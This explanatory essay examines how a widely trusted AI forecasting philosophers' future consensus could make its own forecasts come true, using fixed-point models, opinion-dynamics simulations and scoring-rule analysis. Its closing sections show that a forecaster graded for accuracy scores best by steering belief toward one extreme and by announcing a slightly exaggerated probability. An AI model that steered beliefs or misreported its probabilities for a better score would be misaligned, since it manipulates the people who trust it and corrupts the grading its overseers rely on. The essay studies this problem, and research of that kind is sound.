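# When an AI Could Make Any of Several Future Consensuses Come True by Predicting It

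## Forecasts of opinion that make themselves true

People can react to forecasts about themselves. When a published poll gives one candidate a large lead, some voters stay at home and others join the winning side, so the final count may differ from what it would have been without the poll. A forecast is performative when announcing it changes the chance of the event it describes. Forecasts of opinion are especially prone to this, because they predict what people will think, and hearing a forecast can change what people think.

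Suppose someone asks a widely trusted AI system how likely it is that a survey in 2050 will find most academic philosophers accepting some thesis T that they now dispute, such as that the passage of time is real. Consensus here means only the view that most members of a community hold at a stated date, as a survey would find it, so anyone can check the answer in 2050. But philosophers will read the AI's forecast, and so will their students and the people who hire and fund them. If these readers take it seriously, the forecast becomes one of the causes of the survey result. A confident forecast might even produce the majority it predicts, whether for or against T, and would then look accurate in 2050.

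### Why anyone would ask

Besides curiosity, there is a practical reason. Developers find it easiest to train and grade an AI when somebody can check its answers, and philosophy has no answer key. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares philosophy with other subjects where answers are hard to check, such as predictions about future technology. A grader of those predictions can at least use shorter-range forecasts, or old ones whose dates have passed. In philosophy, and above all in ethics, he writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind".

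We can, however, observe what philosophers come to believe, so one idea is to train or grade an AI on how well it predicts what people will conclude after more thought. A developer would collect each system's probabilities for many disputed theses, wait, survey the philosophers, and reward the systems whose probabilities best fit the answers. For quicker results, the developer could survey a panel after a month of reading and discussion. The hope is that a system that can predict how a long debate will end must have learned something about which arguments survive scrutiny.

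*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes two rival ideas that don't need a future survey. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach. The improved systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This works as long as each generation can recognise better philosophy than it can produce. In the other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways (for example, some might give more weight to intuition and some to simplicity). They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, then ask the philosophical questions of the one that does best.

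Future consensus is a flawed target even if no forecast influences it, because the consensus may be mistaken. Carlsmith grants that one can observe where agreement forms, but points out that whether the agreement is right is a different question. A defender could answer that philosophers learn over time. Serious philosophers once accepted logical positivism, the doctrine that a claim is meaningless unless logic or observation can settle it, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers today plausibly know that it is false. A system that predicted in 1935 that philosophers would abandon the doctrine would have pointed toward the truth.

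That defence works only if arguments did most of the work in changing people's minds. If philosophers drift towards T partly because a trusted AI announced that they would, the 2050 survey measures the AI's influence along with its insight, and the score cannot separate the two. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of machine-learning research on the problem, make the point with a piece of bookkeeping. They split the error of a predictive system, once people have reacted to it, into two parts:

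error after the reaction = error on the population as it was + change in error that the reaction causes

A system can shrink the first part by learning how people are, and the second by steering, which means moving people to where its predictions fit them better. The identity is trivially true, as they admit, but it shows the flaw in the grade. A system that understands the arguments poorly but has a large, trusting readership could outscore a better one that nobody reads.

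Testing on old controversies avoids this problem, because a system that predicts how philosophers in 1980 came to see a dispute from 1950 cannot have influenced them. But its training data may reveal the outcome, so a developer who wants a clean test has to exclude everything written after 1950.

### Merton's bank and the public forecast

Social scientists encountered this problem long before there were AI systems to train. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, introduced the term and explained it with a parable. In 1932, a sound bank with plenty of liquid assets is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and the bank fails within two days, though it would have survived for years without the rumour. Merton observed that predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit.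 In a footnote he also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail.

Merton worried most about the evidence such prophecies leave behind, since the prophet can cite events as proof of having been right all along. His main examples came from American racism. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were shut out of the unions and many jobs could hardly refuse work when employers offered it during strikes, and the unionists took this as confirmation of their belief. In industries where Black workers later gained admission to the unions, he reported, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. An AI's track record could mislead in the same way. If its forecast helps to produce the 2050 majority,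 the survey will count as a success for the AI and give people more reason to trust its next forecast.

Merton required the original belief to be false, which doesn't fit the philosophers well. In 2026 there may be no fact yet about what most of them will think in 2050, in which case a forecast can't yet be false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, loosens the requirement to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". A belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. In one of his examples, a teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted sets harder work and shows more warmth, and the pupil does well. The teacher's belief mattered if the pupil would have done poorly had the teacher thought them mediocre, but if the pupil would have done just as well, the teacher had simply noticed existing talent.

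Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must get the causal order wrong and think the belief only reflected the facts. This rules out conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where every driver knows that people keep left only because they expect others to. The philosophers seem to fall in between, since each could know that the AI is influential and still suppose that the arguments persuaded everybody else.

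Economists came to the subject after their own predictions failed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued that an authoritative economic forecast must change the economy once published, and so invalidate itself. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 by separating private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can alter them. They and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts the same year, found that under quite mild conditions there is a public forecast that comes true even after people react to it.

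A public forecast is one that the people it concerns can read and react to. The 2050 survey could still serve as a test if the forecast were private, with the developer keeping the AI's answer sealed until the results are in. But this helps only the developer, because the person who asked wanted to know now. Once a company has released a system to the public, anyone can ask it the same question and post the reply.

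### How a forecast moves opinion

Deference is the most direct way a forecast of opinion can make itself true. Suppose a reader believes that philosophers will weigh the arguments about T for another two decades, and that the AI can foresee their conclusion. A forecast of a majority for T is then some evidence that the arguments favour T, and the reader may as well accept it today. This inference has some merit. Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly that if AI systems built by very different methods reached similar philosophical answers, that would be evidence that they were tracking the truth. But the inference assumes that those who agree reached their views independently. If the philosophers of 2050 accept T because they too deferred to the forecast, their agreement adds no evidence for T beyond the forecast itself.

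People can conform to a forecast without respecting the AI's judgement. Some dislike being in a minority, or expect to lose invitations and jobs for holding a losing position, so they may adopt the predicted view simply because they expect others to believe the forecast. This process can reinforce itself. In Biggs's account of a bank run, each withdrawal makes the remaining depositors more likely to think the bank is insolvent. Similarly, each philosopher who comes to accept T makes the predicted majority more believable to the rest. A forecast can also push people away from the predicted view. Simon considered underdog effects in elections as well as bandwagon effects, and philosophers tend to be contrary. Experiments are needed to measure how strong these tendencies are.

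A forecast can also move the consensus without changing anybody's mind, by redirecting attention, jobs and money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes this pattern for predictions of when AI will match human ability at most work. Optimistic forecasts draw in funding and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. The study's best example is Moore's law, which started as an observation about progress in computer chips and became the baseline for the American semiconductor industry's planning. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry could see that a company that didn't keep up with the predicted pace would fall behind.

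Philosophers face no commercial penalty of that kind, and the RAND study does not discuss them, so the comparison is limited. But a forecast that T will win could still help make itself true. A student who hears it might write a thesis on what follows from T. A department might hire in the growing field, a foundation might pay for research that assumes T, and T's critics might retire without successors. The 2050 survey would cover the philosophers who hold posts by then, and fewer of them would be critics of T.

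Forecasts need readers to influence opinion, and AI systems have many. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure was 900 million in late February, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. The number of people is probably lower, since Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that a study by OpenAI acknowledges that people with multiple accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Even so, no pundit has had an audience this large, and people who ask the same system the same question are likely to get much the same answer.

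In August 2026 the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) carried a complaint by the philosopher Dan Kaufman about colleagues who are "actively embracing AI in their research" and the many others who sympathise with them. The complaint rests on one critic's impression of social media rather than a count, but it suggests that some of the philosophers whose opinions the AI would be forecasting already consult one.

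The AI system they consult, even a widely used one, may be bad at predicting philosophers' views. Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI* (2026) compared ChatGPT's predictions of how philosophers would react to PhilLit, an AI research tool, with the discussion that followed. ChatGPT had predicted a debate about method, but many commenters treated the tool as a stand-in for larger worries about academic identity and technological domination. ChatGPT's explanation was that it had underestimated how symbolically charged AI had become within philosophy. This was a single comment thread in February 2026, so it tells us little about forecasts over decades.

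### One correct forecast, or several

A forecast can influence opinion even when only one forecast would be accurate. Suppose that the survey will find a modest majority for T whatever the AI announces, but that the majority will be slightly larger after a confident forecast in favour and slightly smaller after a confident forecast against. The AI has to allow for its own effect on the result, but once it does, the only accurate forecast is a modest majority for T.

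With a stronger reaction, accuracy no longer singles out one forecast. If philosophers would accept view T after hearing that they were going to, and would abandon it after hearing the opposite, two incompatible forecasts would each come true. Merton's bank failed because depositors expected it to fail, and would have survived if they had expected it to. Traffic predictions tend to make themselves false, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, because drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up. Which pattern a community follows depends on its response function, which gives the chance of the event for each forecast that might be announced.

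A forecast that makes itself true does not thereby make T true. A bank's failure consists largely in what its depositors do, but whether time really passes does not depend on how philosophers vote. The AI might therefore be able to bring about either of two opposite consensuses, at least one of which would be mistaken.

If several forecasts would each come true once announced, the AI might pick one by deliberately weighing the alternatives, or because of a quirk of training that nobody noticed. Forecasting may then amount to choosing what philosophers will believe. If so, the choice needs some guide other than accuracy. The AI could go by its own judgment of whether T is true, by what philosophers would have concluded had they heard no forecast, or by what they would want it to do, but these guides can favor different forecasts.

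It is also doubtful whether anyone can legitimately make such a choice, however well they make it. Carlsmith thinks philosophers still poorly understand which ways of influencing a person are manipulative, and he describes a case in which asking for permission does not help. An AI can tell that people's answers to a question will depend on how it presents the question. If it asks them which presentation they prefer, it has to choose how to present that question too.

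## When several forecasts would each come true

Morgenstern worried that public forecasts defeat themselves. Suppose an AI announces a 30% chance that the 2050 survey will find a majority for T. Readers find this discouraging, and the chance falls to 23%. If the AI announced 23% instead, readers would react to that figure and the chance would fall again, so every correction seems to need another.

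### Why a correct public forecast exists

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Simon, in his election paper of the same year, avoided the endless corrections by looking for a forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it. If p is the announced chance, the response function R gives the chance that results, R(p). A self-fulfilling forecast, or fixed point, is any p for which R(p) = p.

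Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the proof as a drawing exercise. The drawing is a square with the announced chance along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two chances are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response function R is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, since R(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it, since R(1) cannot be more than 1. If the curve has no gaps, the intermediate value theorem applied to R(p) − p shows that it meets the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication.

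The proof also works for philosophers who rebel against whatever forecast they hear. A higher forecast then makes the outcome less likely, so the curve slopes downward and crosses the diagonal exactly once. That leaves only one correct forecast.

The weak point is the assumption that the curve has no gaps. If philosophers were so contrary that any forecast of 50% or more cut the chance to 20%, and any lower forecast raised it to 80%, no announced number would be correct. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think real social reactions are discontinuous so often that the 1954 result rarely applies. This seems less worrying for a large community, because its members would change their minds at different levels of the forecast, which would smooth out the total. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan 1980) also models an economy under uncertainty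 and finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025) is more optimistic about accuracy than earlier work. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, he proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them. By "accurately" he means roughly that a chosen set of tests cannot distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones. He adds that such predictions are often undesirable.

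The 1954 argument guarantees at least one crossing but doesn't limit how many there are. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, put the result as "at least one correct prediction exists". A curve that starts above the diagonal, ends below it and never merely touches it must cross an odd number of times, so if it crosses more than once, it crosses at least three times. Economists later built models with several self-fulfilling outcomes. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) mentions one by Azariadis, about production and consumption across generations, in which self-fulfilling prophecies make up between a third and a half of the possible price equilibria.

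### A community with three self-fulfilling forecasts

Suppose the philosophers' response function is

R(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−8(p − 0.45)))

where the event is still a majority for T in the 2050 survey. This is an S-shaped curve. The 0.45 is the forecast that would make the result a toss-up, and the 8 sets how sharply the chance changes around that level. Both numbers are invented, since nobody has measured such a function for philosophers. The curve runs from R(0) = 0.027 to R(1) = 0.988, so even a forecast of certain defeat would leave T a small chance. The AI's unlucky forecast of 30% also comes from this curve, since R(0.30) = 0.23.

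The curve crosses the diagonal three times, at about 0.035, 0.40 and 0.987. If the AI announces a 3.5% chance of a majority for T, the chance becomes 3.5%, and the same holds for 98.7%. The philosophers, their arguments and the truth about T are the same in both cases. The AI could also announce 40% and be right, but that forecast is fragile.

To see why it is fragile, suppose people react to their own expectations as they would to a forecast they believe, then adjust those expectations to the result. If they expect a chance of 0.30, the actual chance becomes 0.231. Once they notice this and expect 0.231, the chance drops to 0.148, and it keeps falling. The table shows this process from two starting points, and also for a gentler curve that uses 3 instead of 8.

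| Coefficient | Starting expectation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.231 | 0.148 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.767 | 0.926 | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.389 | 0.455 | 0.503 | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.636 |

A fixed point is stable if expectations return to it after a small disturbance. Whether they do depends on the slope of the curve there, which is the factor by which one round of reaction multiplies a small error. The slope is about 0.27 at the low fixed point and 0.11 at the high one, so errors shrink quickly at both. At the middle one it is 1.9, so errors nearly double each round. Expectations that start at 0.39 drift down to 0.035, and those that start at 0.41 drift up to 0.987.

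The middle fixed point therefore matters mostly as a boundary. The basin of a stable fixed point is the range of starting expectations from which repeated reaction leads to it. Here the low basin runs from 0 to just under 0.40, and the high basin takes up the rest. If the philosophers' baseline, their expectation before any forecast, is 0.30, it would fall to 0.035 without the AI. An AI that they believed could announce 0.987 and be right. It could also announce 0.50. That forecast would be inaccurate, because the chance would become 0.60, but it would move them into the high basin. If later forecasters published corrected figures, each one would raise the community's expectations further.

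Economists find the same pattern in other fields. *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects* (2026) models developers who gain more from building in a district when others build more there. When this effect is strong, there is a low and a high stable level of building, and an unstable level between them that separates their basins. The model's equations imply that if one large developer commits to building slightly more than the middle level, only the high level remains an equilibrium. A trusted forecaster could have a similar effect by publishing a forecast, without having to build anything.

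When there is more than one fixed point, three may also be the typical number. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) reports on a model of competing firms in which about 3.3 million parameter settings had several equilibria. Of those, 99.49% had exactly three, two stable and one unstable. In that model, the choice between the stable equilibria mostly determines which firm gets the market, without changing the firms' total surplus. A choice between two opposite consensuses about time would matter more.

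Random events, such as a brilliant paper or the death of a leading critic, could also push a community across the boundary. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that small disturbances favour some equilibria over others in the very long run, but that the time needed to reach them can grow exponentially with the size of the population. A bad equilibrium can therefore last a long time, quite possibly past the survey date of 2050.

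### How strong the reaction has to be

With 3 in place of 8, the curve rises too gently to cross the diagonal more than once. The only fixed point is near 0.64, and every starting expectation leads there. An honest AI then has only one accurate forecast to give.

Suppose a and b are two different fixed points. Then R(b) − R(a) = b − a, so the curve's average slope between them is 1. A curve whose slope is below 1 everywhere can therefore have only one fixed point. If there are two, the curve must be steeper than 1 somewhere between them, unless it follows the diagonal the whole way.

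For an S-shaped curve of this kind with coefficient k, the slope at any point is k × R × (1 − R). The curve is steepest when R is one half, where its slope is k/4. That is 2 when k is 8 and 0.75 when k is 3. There can be several fixed points only if k is above 4.

The AI has a choice of forecasts that would come true only if people react strongly to forecasts, so that the curve is steep, and the contest is fairly open. With the coefficient at 8, three fixed points exist only if the toss-up level lies between about 0.37 and 0.63. If philosophers became slightly more favorable to T, so that the level fell from 0.45 to 0.36, the low fixed point would vanish and only a forecast of a very likely majority would come true. If they became less favorable and the level rose to 0.64, only a very low forecast would come true.

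A similar condition holds for machine-learning systems that learn from people who react to them. A developer trains a model, deploys it, collects new data after people have reacted, retrains, and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that this process leads to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model;
- γ measures how sharply the model's error grows as its settings move away from the best ones;
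- β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error.

In the philosophers' case, this reduces to the slope condition. Suppose the AI's error is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome. Then γ and β are equal, and the best forecast for any data set is the frequency found in it, so retraining replaces p with R(p), as in the table. The sensitivity ε is the steepest slope of R, so the condition is that this slope is below 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also give the speed of convergence. With a steepest slope of 0.75, the distance to the fixed point shrinks by at least a quarter each round, so at most 6% of it is left after ten rounds. When the condition fails, the theorem does not apply, but there may still be only one fixed point, as there is when the coefficient is 8 and the toss-up level is 0.64.

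The slope of R depends on the strength of a prediction's effect and on the share of people whom a small change in the model affects, the two sources of sensitivity that Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) identify in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*. For a forecast of a majority, it also depends on how uncertain the result would otherwise be. Suppose that raising the announced chance from 0 to 1 would raise T's expected share of the survey linearly by *a* percentage points, and that everything else that could happen by 2050 adds normally distributed uncertainty with a standard deviation of *s* points. The steepest slope of R is then about 0.4 × *a*/*s*, so R can have several fixed points only if *a* is more than about 2.5 times *s*.

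In a close contest that observers can otherwise predict to within a couple of points, a swing of six points would be enough. Nobody can predict philosophers' opinions that accurately decades ahead. If s were 10 points, the swing would have to exceed 25 points, and a slope of 2 would require 50. If forecasts have only small effects on individual opinion, several different forecasts are therefore more likely to be able to come true shortly before a close vote than 24 years before a survey, unless the effects build up as readers influence each other.

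Having many forecasters does not by itself produce several equilibria. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a result by Narang and colleagues for several systems that each affect the data the others learn from. Under smoothness and convexity assumptions like those above, these systems still have a unique stable equilibrium. But those assumptions fail when each person's best choice changes abruptly with what others do.

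Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) study a game of that kind in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*. Each player can pay into a common project, and if too few contribute, everyone risks losing what they have. Say there are 100 players and the project needs 50 contributors. A player who fully trusts the forecast contributes only if it predicts exactly 49 other contributors, because otherwise their contribution wouldn't change whether the project succeeds. A forecast that 50 named people will contribute comes true, because each of them sees that the project would fail without them. A forecast that nobody will contribute also comes true. Góis and colleagues write that "different predictions may be equally correct".

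Far more starting forecasts lead to zero contributors than to the other correct forecast. If the forecaster starts by predicting 60 contributors, everybody concludes that the project can do without them, nobody contributes, and the retrained forecast of zero stays correct from then on. The paper proves that retraining for accuracy settles within two steps, and that the probability of ending with no contributors approaches 1 as the group grows. The proof assumes that everyone trusts the forecaster completely and belongs to one group. It also concerns people deciding whether to pay for a project, which is different from philosophers forming opinions. But the example shows how a forecaster with no preference about the outcome can nearly always end up at the worse of two correct forecasts.

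### Opinions that spread from person to person

A single response function leaves out how philosophers influence each other. Models of opinion include this influence. Some allow several outcomes and others don't, mainly because they differ in how much people hold on to their own views.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which people hold quite firmly to their first opinions. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At every step, the person's new opinion is a weighted average of their first opinion, which has a fixed weight λ, and the opinions they see from their contacts. An AI alters those opinions before the person sees them, as when a platform offers to improve users' posts. In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion x part of the way towards a neutral point ν, so that others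 see m × x + (1 − m) × ν, where m is below 1.

This model has exactly one equilibrium, for the same reason as the gentle curve. Changing everyone's current opinions by one unit changes the next round's opinions by at most m × (1 − λ), which is below 1, so differences shrink toward zero wherever people start. The AI acts like an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes, and it moves the equilibrium without adding another.

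The move can still be large. When everyone has the same λ and influence is balanced across the network, the shift in average opinion is the AI's average one-off bias multiplied by (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)). With λ = 0.3, m = 0.8, a neutral point of 0.8 and an average first opinion of 0.40, the average one-off bias is 0.08. The average opinion nevertheless ends at about 0.53, because people react to altered opinions and the AI then alters their reactions. An AI that only polished people's posts would therefore move the average from the negative side to the positive side, even though there were never two consensuses to choose between.

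Tsirtsis and colleagues also estimated such alterations from real systems by asking nine language models to draft or improve posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. All nine shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. The researchers then put Gemma 3's alterations into a simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. With 60% of users adopting the AI, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The estimated alterations were nonlinear, so the proof of a single equilibrium no longer applied. Some individuals' opinions never settled, though the average did.

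This model could have several equilibria only if the AI enlarged differences of opinion somewhere in the range of views. With λ = 0.3, it would have to make a small difference between two moderate views more than 1.4 times as large. An AI that polishes posts has little reason to do that in general, but one that forecasts which view will win might do it, because it can tell readers that T will almost certainly prevail when the community is split only 55 to 45.

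*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models users who judge one after another whether a news story is real or fake. Each user has a private impression, which is right with probability q, and sees the judgments of earlier users. All users also see the same AI verdict, which is right with probability α. If the AI is at least as accurate as one private impression, the first user follows it even when her own impression disagrees. Her judgment therefore reveals nothing about her impression, so the second user is in the same position and also follows the AI, as does everyone after him. The crowd ends up unanimously agreeing with the AI, whichever verdict it gives.

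If the AI is less accurate than a private impression, early users still act on their own impressions and can overturn its verdict. But overturning it takes two dissenters in a row, while a first user whose impression agrees with the AI is enough to lock it in. With q = 0.7, the crowd ends up with the AI's verdict 89% of the time when the AI is right and 38% of the time when it is wrong. These figures hold for any AI less accurate than the users.

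To see how real people weigh an AI's verdict, Lu and colleagues fitted the model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 participants. The AI was right 75% of the time, while the participants' own impressions were right 51.5% of the time. Perfectly rational participants would all have followed the AI. But the average participant gave its verdict about half the weight of their own impression (a ratio of 0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.67), though as much weight as three or four earlier judgments by other people. A minority gave it more weight than their own impression and would have followed it from the start.

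So, at least when judging headlines, the average participant was too stubborn for the AI to settle the matter at once. Philosophers, who have written books defending their impressions of T, may be even more stubborn, though their students may not be. The experiment also used an AI that reported on a fact, whereas a forecast of consensus tells people what others will think.

### Simulated communities

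In a third model, the AI also learns from the people it influences. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people make their own noisy measurements and consult the AI, which forms its estimate from theirs. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although its answer already contains their own opinion, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from this double-counted evidence, and the next round overcounts it further.

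The outcome depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. Let λ1 be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ2 the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own belief. If (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 is below 1, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong value. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough to pass this threshold. The threshold closely resembles the slope condition, because in both cases a loop that multiplies a disturbance by more than 1 lets early accidents decide the outcome. Qiu and colleagues caution that large groups don't automatically pass it, because people tend to trust each voice less as the number of voices grows.

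They also ran a simulation in which agents expressed their opinions in words. One hundred agents, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano, started with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round the agents consulted an authority, also played by that model. They regarded it as an expert, but it formed its view only by reading theirs. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether history will judge the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure by her own ideals because she did not retire in time. Opinions on it began in two opposed clusters with an average near 0.5 and ended tightly packed around 0.9.

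This looks like the S-shaped curve, with two stable ends and an unstable middle, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the groups that ended near 0.1 and those that ended near 0.9 were discussing different topics. On each topic, the agents might have been heading for the one view that GPT-4.1 Nano tends toward. Showing that one community could have gone either way would require starting the same agents on the same topic, having the authority announce opposite conclusions in separate runs, and finding that both conclusions last.

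He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, come closer to the necessary comparison, because they ran the same discussion with and without outside influence. They simulated 200 human-like agents, whose starting opinions came from real Reddit users, for 50 rounds on each of four topics. In a second run they added 80 AI agents that argued throughout against the initial majority. The share of human-like agents who took the AI agents' side at the end changed as follows:

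| Topic | Side the AI agents took | Share without them | Share with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The 80 AI agents caused large changes on capitalism and Brexit, but they didn't change the majority position on any of the four topics. Support for capitalism fell from 89.4% to 58.8%, and most agents still had no clear position on Brexit. He and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. That is hard to reconcile with the runs without AI agents, which ended with more support for capitalism than for feminism (79.5%).

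The study's most useful test of stability was to remove the AI agents partway through the abortion discussion. If the community had moved into a new basin, it would stay there instead of drifting back. When the AI agents left after 10 rounds, opinion returned almost to where it would have been without them. When they left after 30, opposition at round 50 was about 5.5 percentage points higher than it would have been without them, an increase similar to the one seen when they stayed. This fits a small but lasting shift, though 20 further rounds may be too few to tell a new stable level from a slow return.

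The effect also did not grow smoothly with the number of AI agents. Five or 20 had no detectable effect, 40 had some, and 80 and 160 had progressively more. In a smaller group of 50 human-like agents, a single AI agent whose posts everyone could see raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9%. A widely used AI is similarly visible. But the AI agents in these simulations posed as ordinary participants and argued for a position. None of them predicted what the group would come to believe, so the results are more direct evidence about persuasion than about forecasting.

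Simulations like these can show that certain rules of behaviour are enough to produce lock-in, and can suggest what to measure. We can't use them to estimate how steep the response function of real philosophers is, because the researchers build in much of the answer. Qiu and colleagues, for example, instructed their agents how far to trust the authority. They also note that how often agents hedged their views, rather than moving to an extreme, varied with the language model used, so some of the behaviour comes from the model and is not a feature of communities in general. The human-like agents in the other study adopted their assigned starting positions imperfectly, with an accuracy score (macro-F1) of 0.68 out of 1, against 0.39 for a baseline.

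The short timescale is another problem. Fifty or 200 rounds of exchanging short posts, with no new evidence, are closer to a long evening online than to 24 years of philosophy, in which people publish new arguments, some participants retire and others join. Qiu and colleagues list the lack of new evidence as a gap to fill, since a belief is locked in only if it resists evidence against it.

Qiu and colleagues looked for traces of the loop among real users, in a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages on moral, political and religious matters fell over time for people who used GPT-4 but rose for those who used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The release of several new versions coincided with a downward turn in variety. Qiu and colleagues regard this as only early evidence, because other changes over the same period could explain it. To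 estimate R itself, researchers would have to give comparable groups of people different forecasts and record what they later believed.

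## What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy announces

When any of several forecasts would come true if announced, the usual ways of grading forecasts still give some of them higher scores than others, and can give the highest score to a forecast that is slightly wrong. Rewarding an AI for accuracy in these ways is therefore not neutral among the forecasts, though a developer might expect it to be.

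### Grading a forecast that changes nothing

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that forecasters expect their best score when they announce the probability they believe, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The simplest is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who announces 0.70 gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

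If p is the announced chance and q the true one, the average loss works out as

expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term penalizes misreporting, and the second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. When q is 0.70, an honest forecaster expects to lose 0.21, one who announces 0.80 expects to lose 0.22, and one who announces certainty expects to lose 0.30. If the forecast has no effect on q, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, by telling the truth. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, has the same property. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

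### The most predictable future scores best

If readers react, q becomes R(p), and the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the event less uncertain. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the expected loss is p(1 − p). This loss is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For the philosophers' response function with coefficient 8, the losses are as follows.

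| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 0.035 (fixed point) | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 0.40 (fixed point) | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.987 (fixed point) | 0.987 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.012 |

Of the three honest forecasts, 0.987 has the lowest loss, so an AI that cared only about its score would prefer the future in which philosophers accept T. This would be so whether or not T is true, because the loss doesn't depend on T's merits. If the toss-up level were 0.55 instead of 0.45, the curve would be mirrored, with fixed points near 0.013, 0.60 and 0.965. The same AI would then prefer the future in which T almost certainly fails to win a majority.

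Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Under any strictly proper scoring rule (one for which honesty is the only best policy when the forecast has no effect), a fixed point that lies between other fixed points never scores best among them. With two possible outcomes, either the highest or the lowest fixed point always scores best, and which one does can depend on the rule. The Brier score is symmetric between the outcomes, so the fixed point further from one half scores best, but under some strictly proper rules the highest always does. A developer could therefore determine which consensus the AI prefers by choosing a scoring rule, without having considered the question.

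### Why the best score goes to an exaggeration

The last row of the table has a lower loss than any honest forecast. Announcing certainty instead of 0.987 adds about 0.0001 to the AI's loss for misreporting. But it also raises the chance of a majority from 0.987 to 0.988, which reduces the loss from uncertainty by about 0.0013. For the same reason, announcing 0 has a lower loss than the honest forecast of 0.035.

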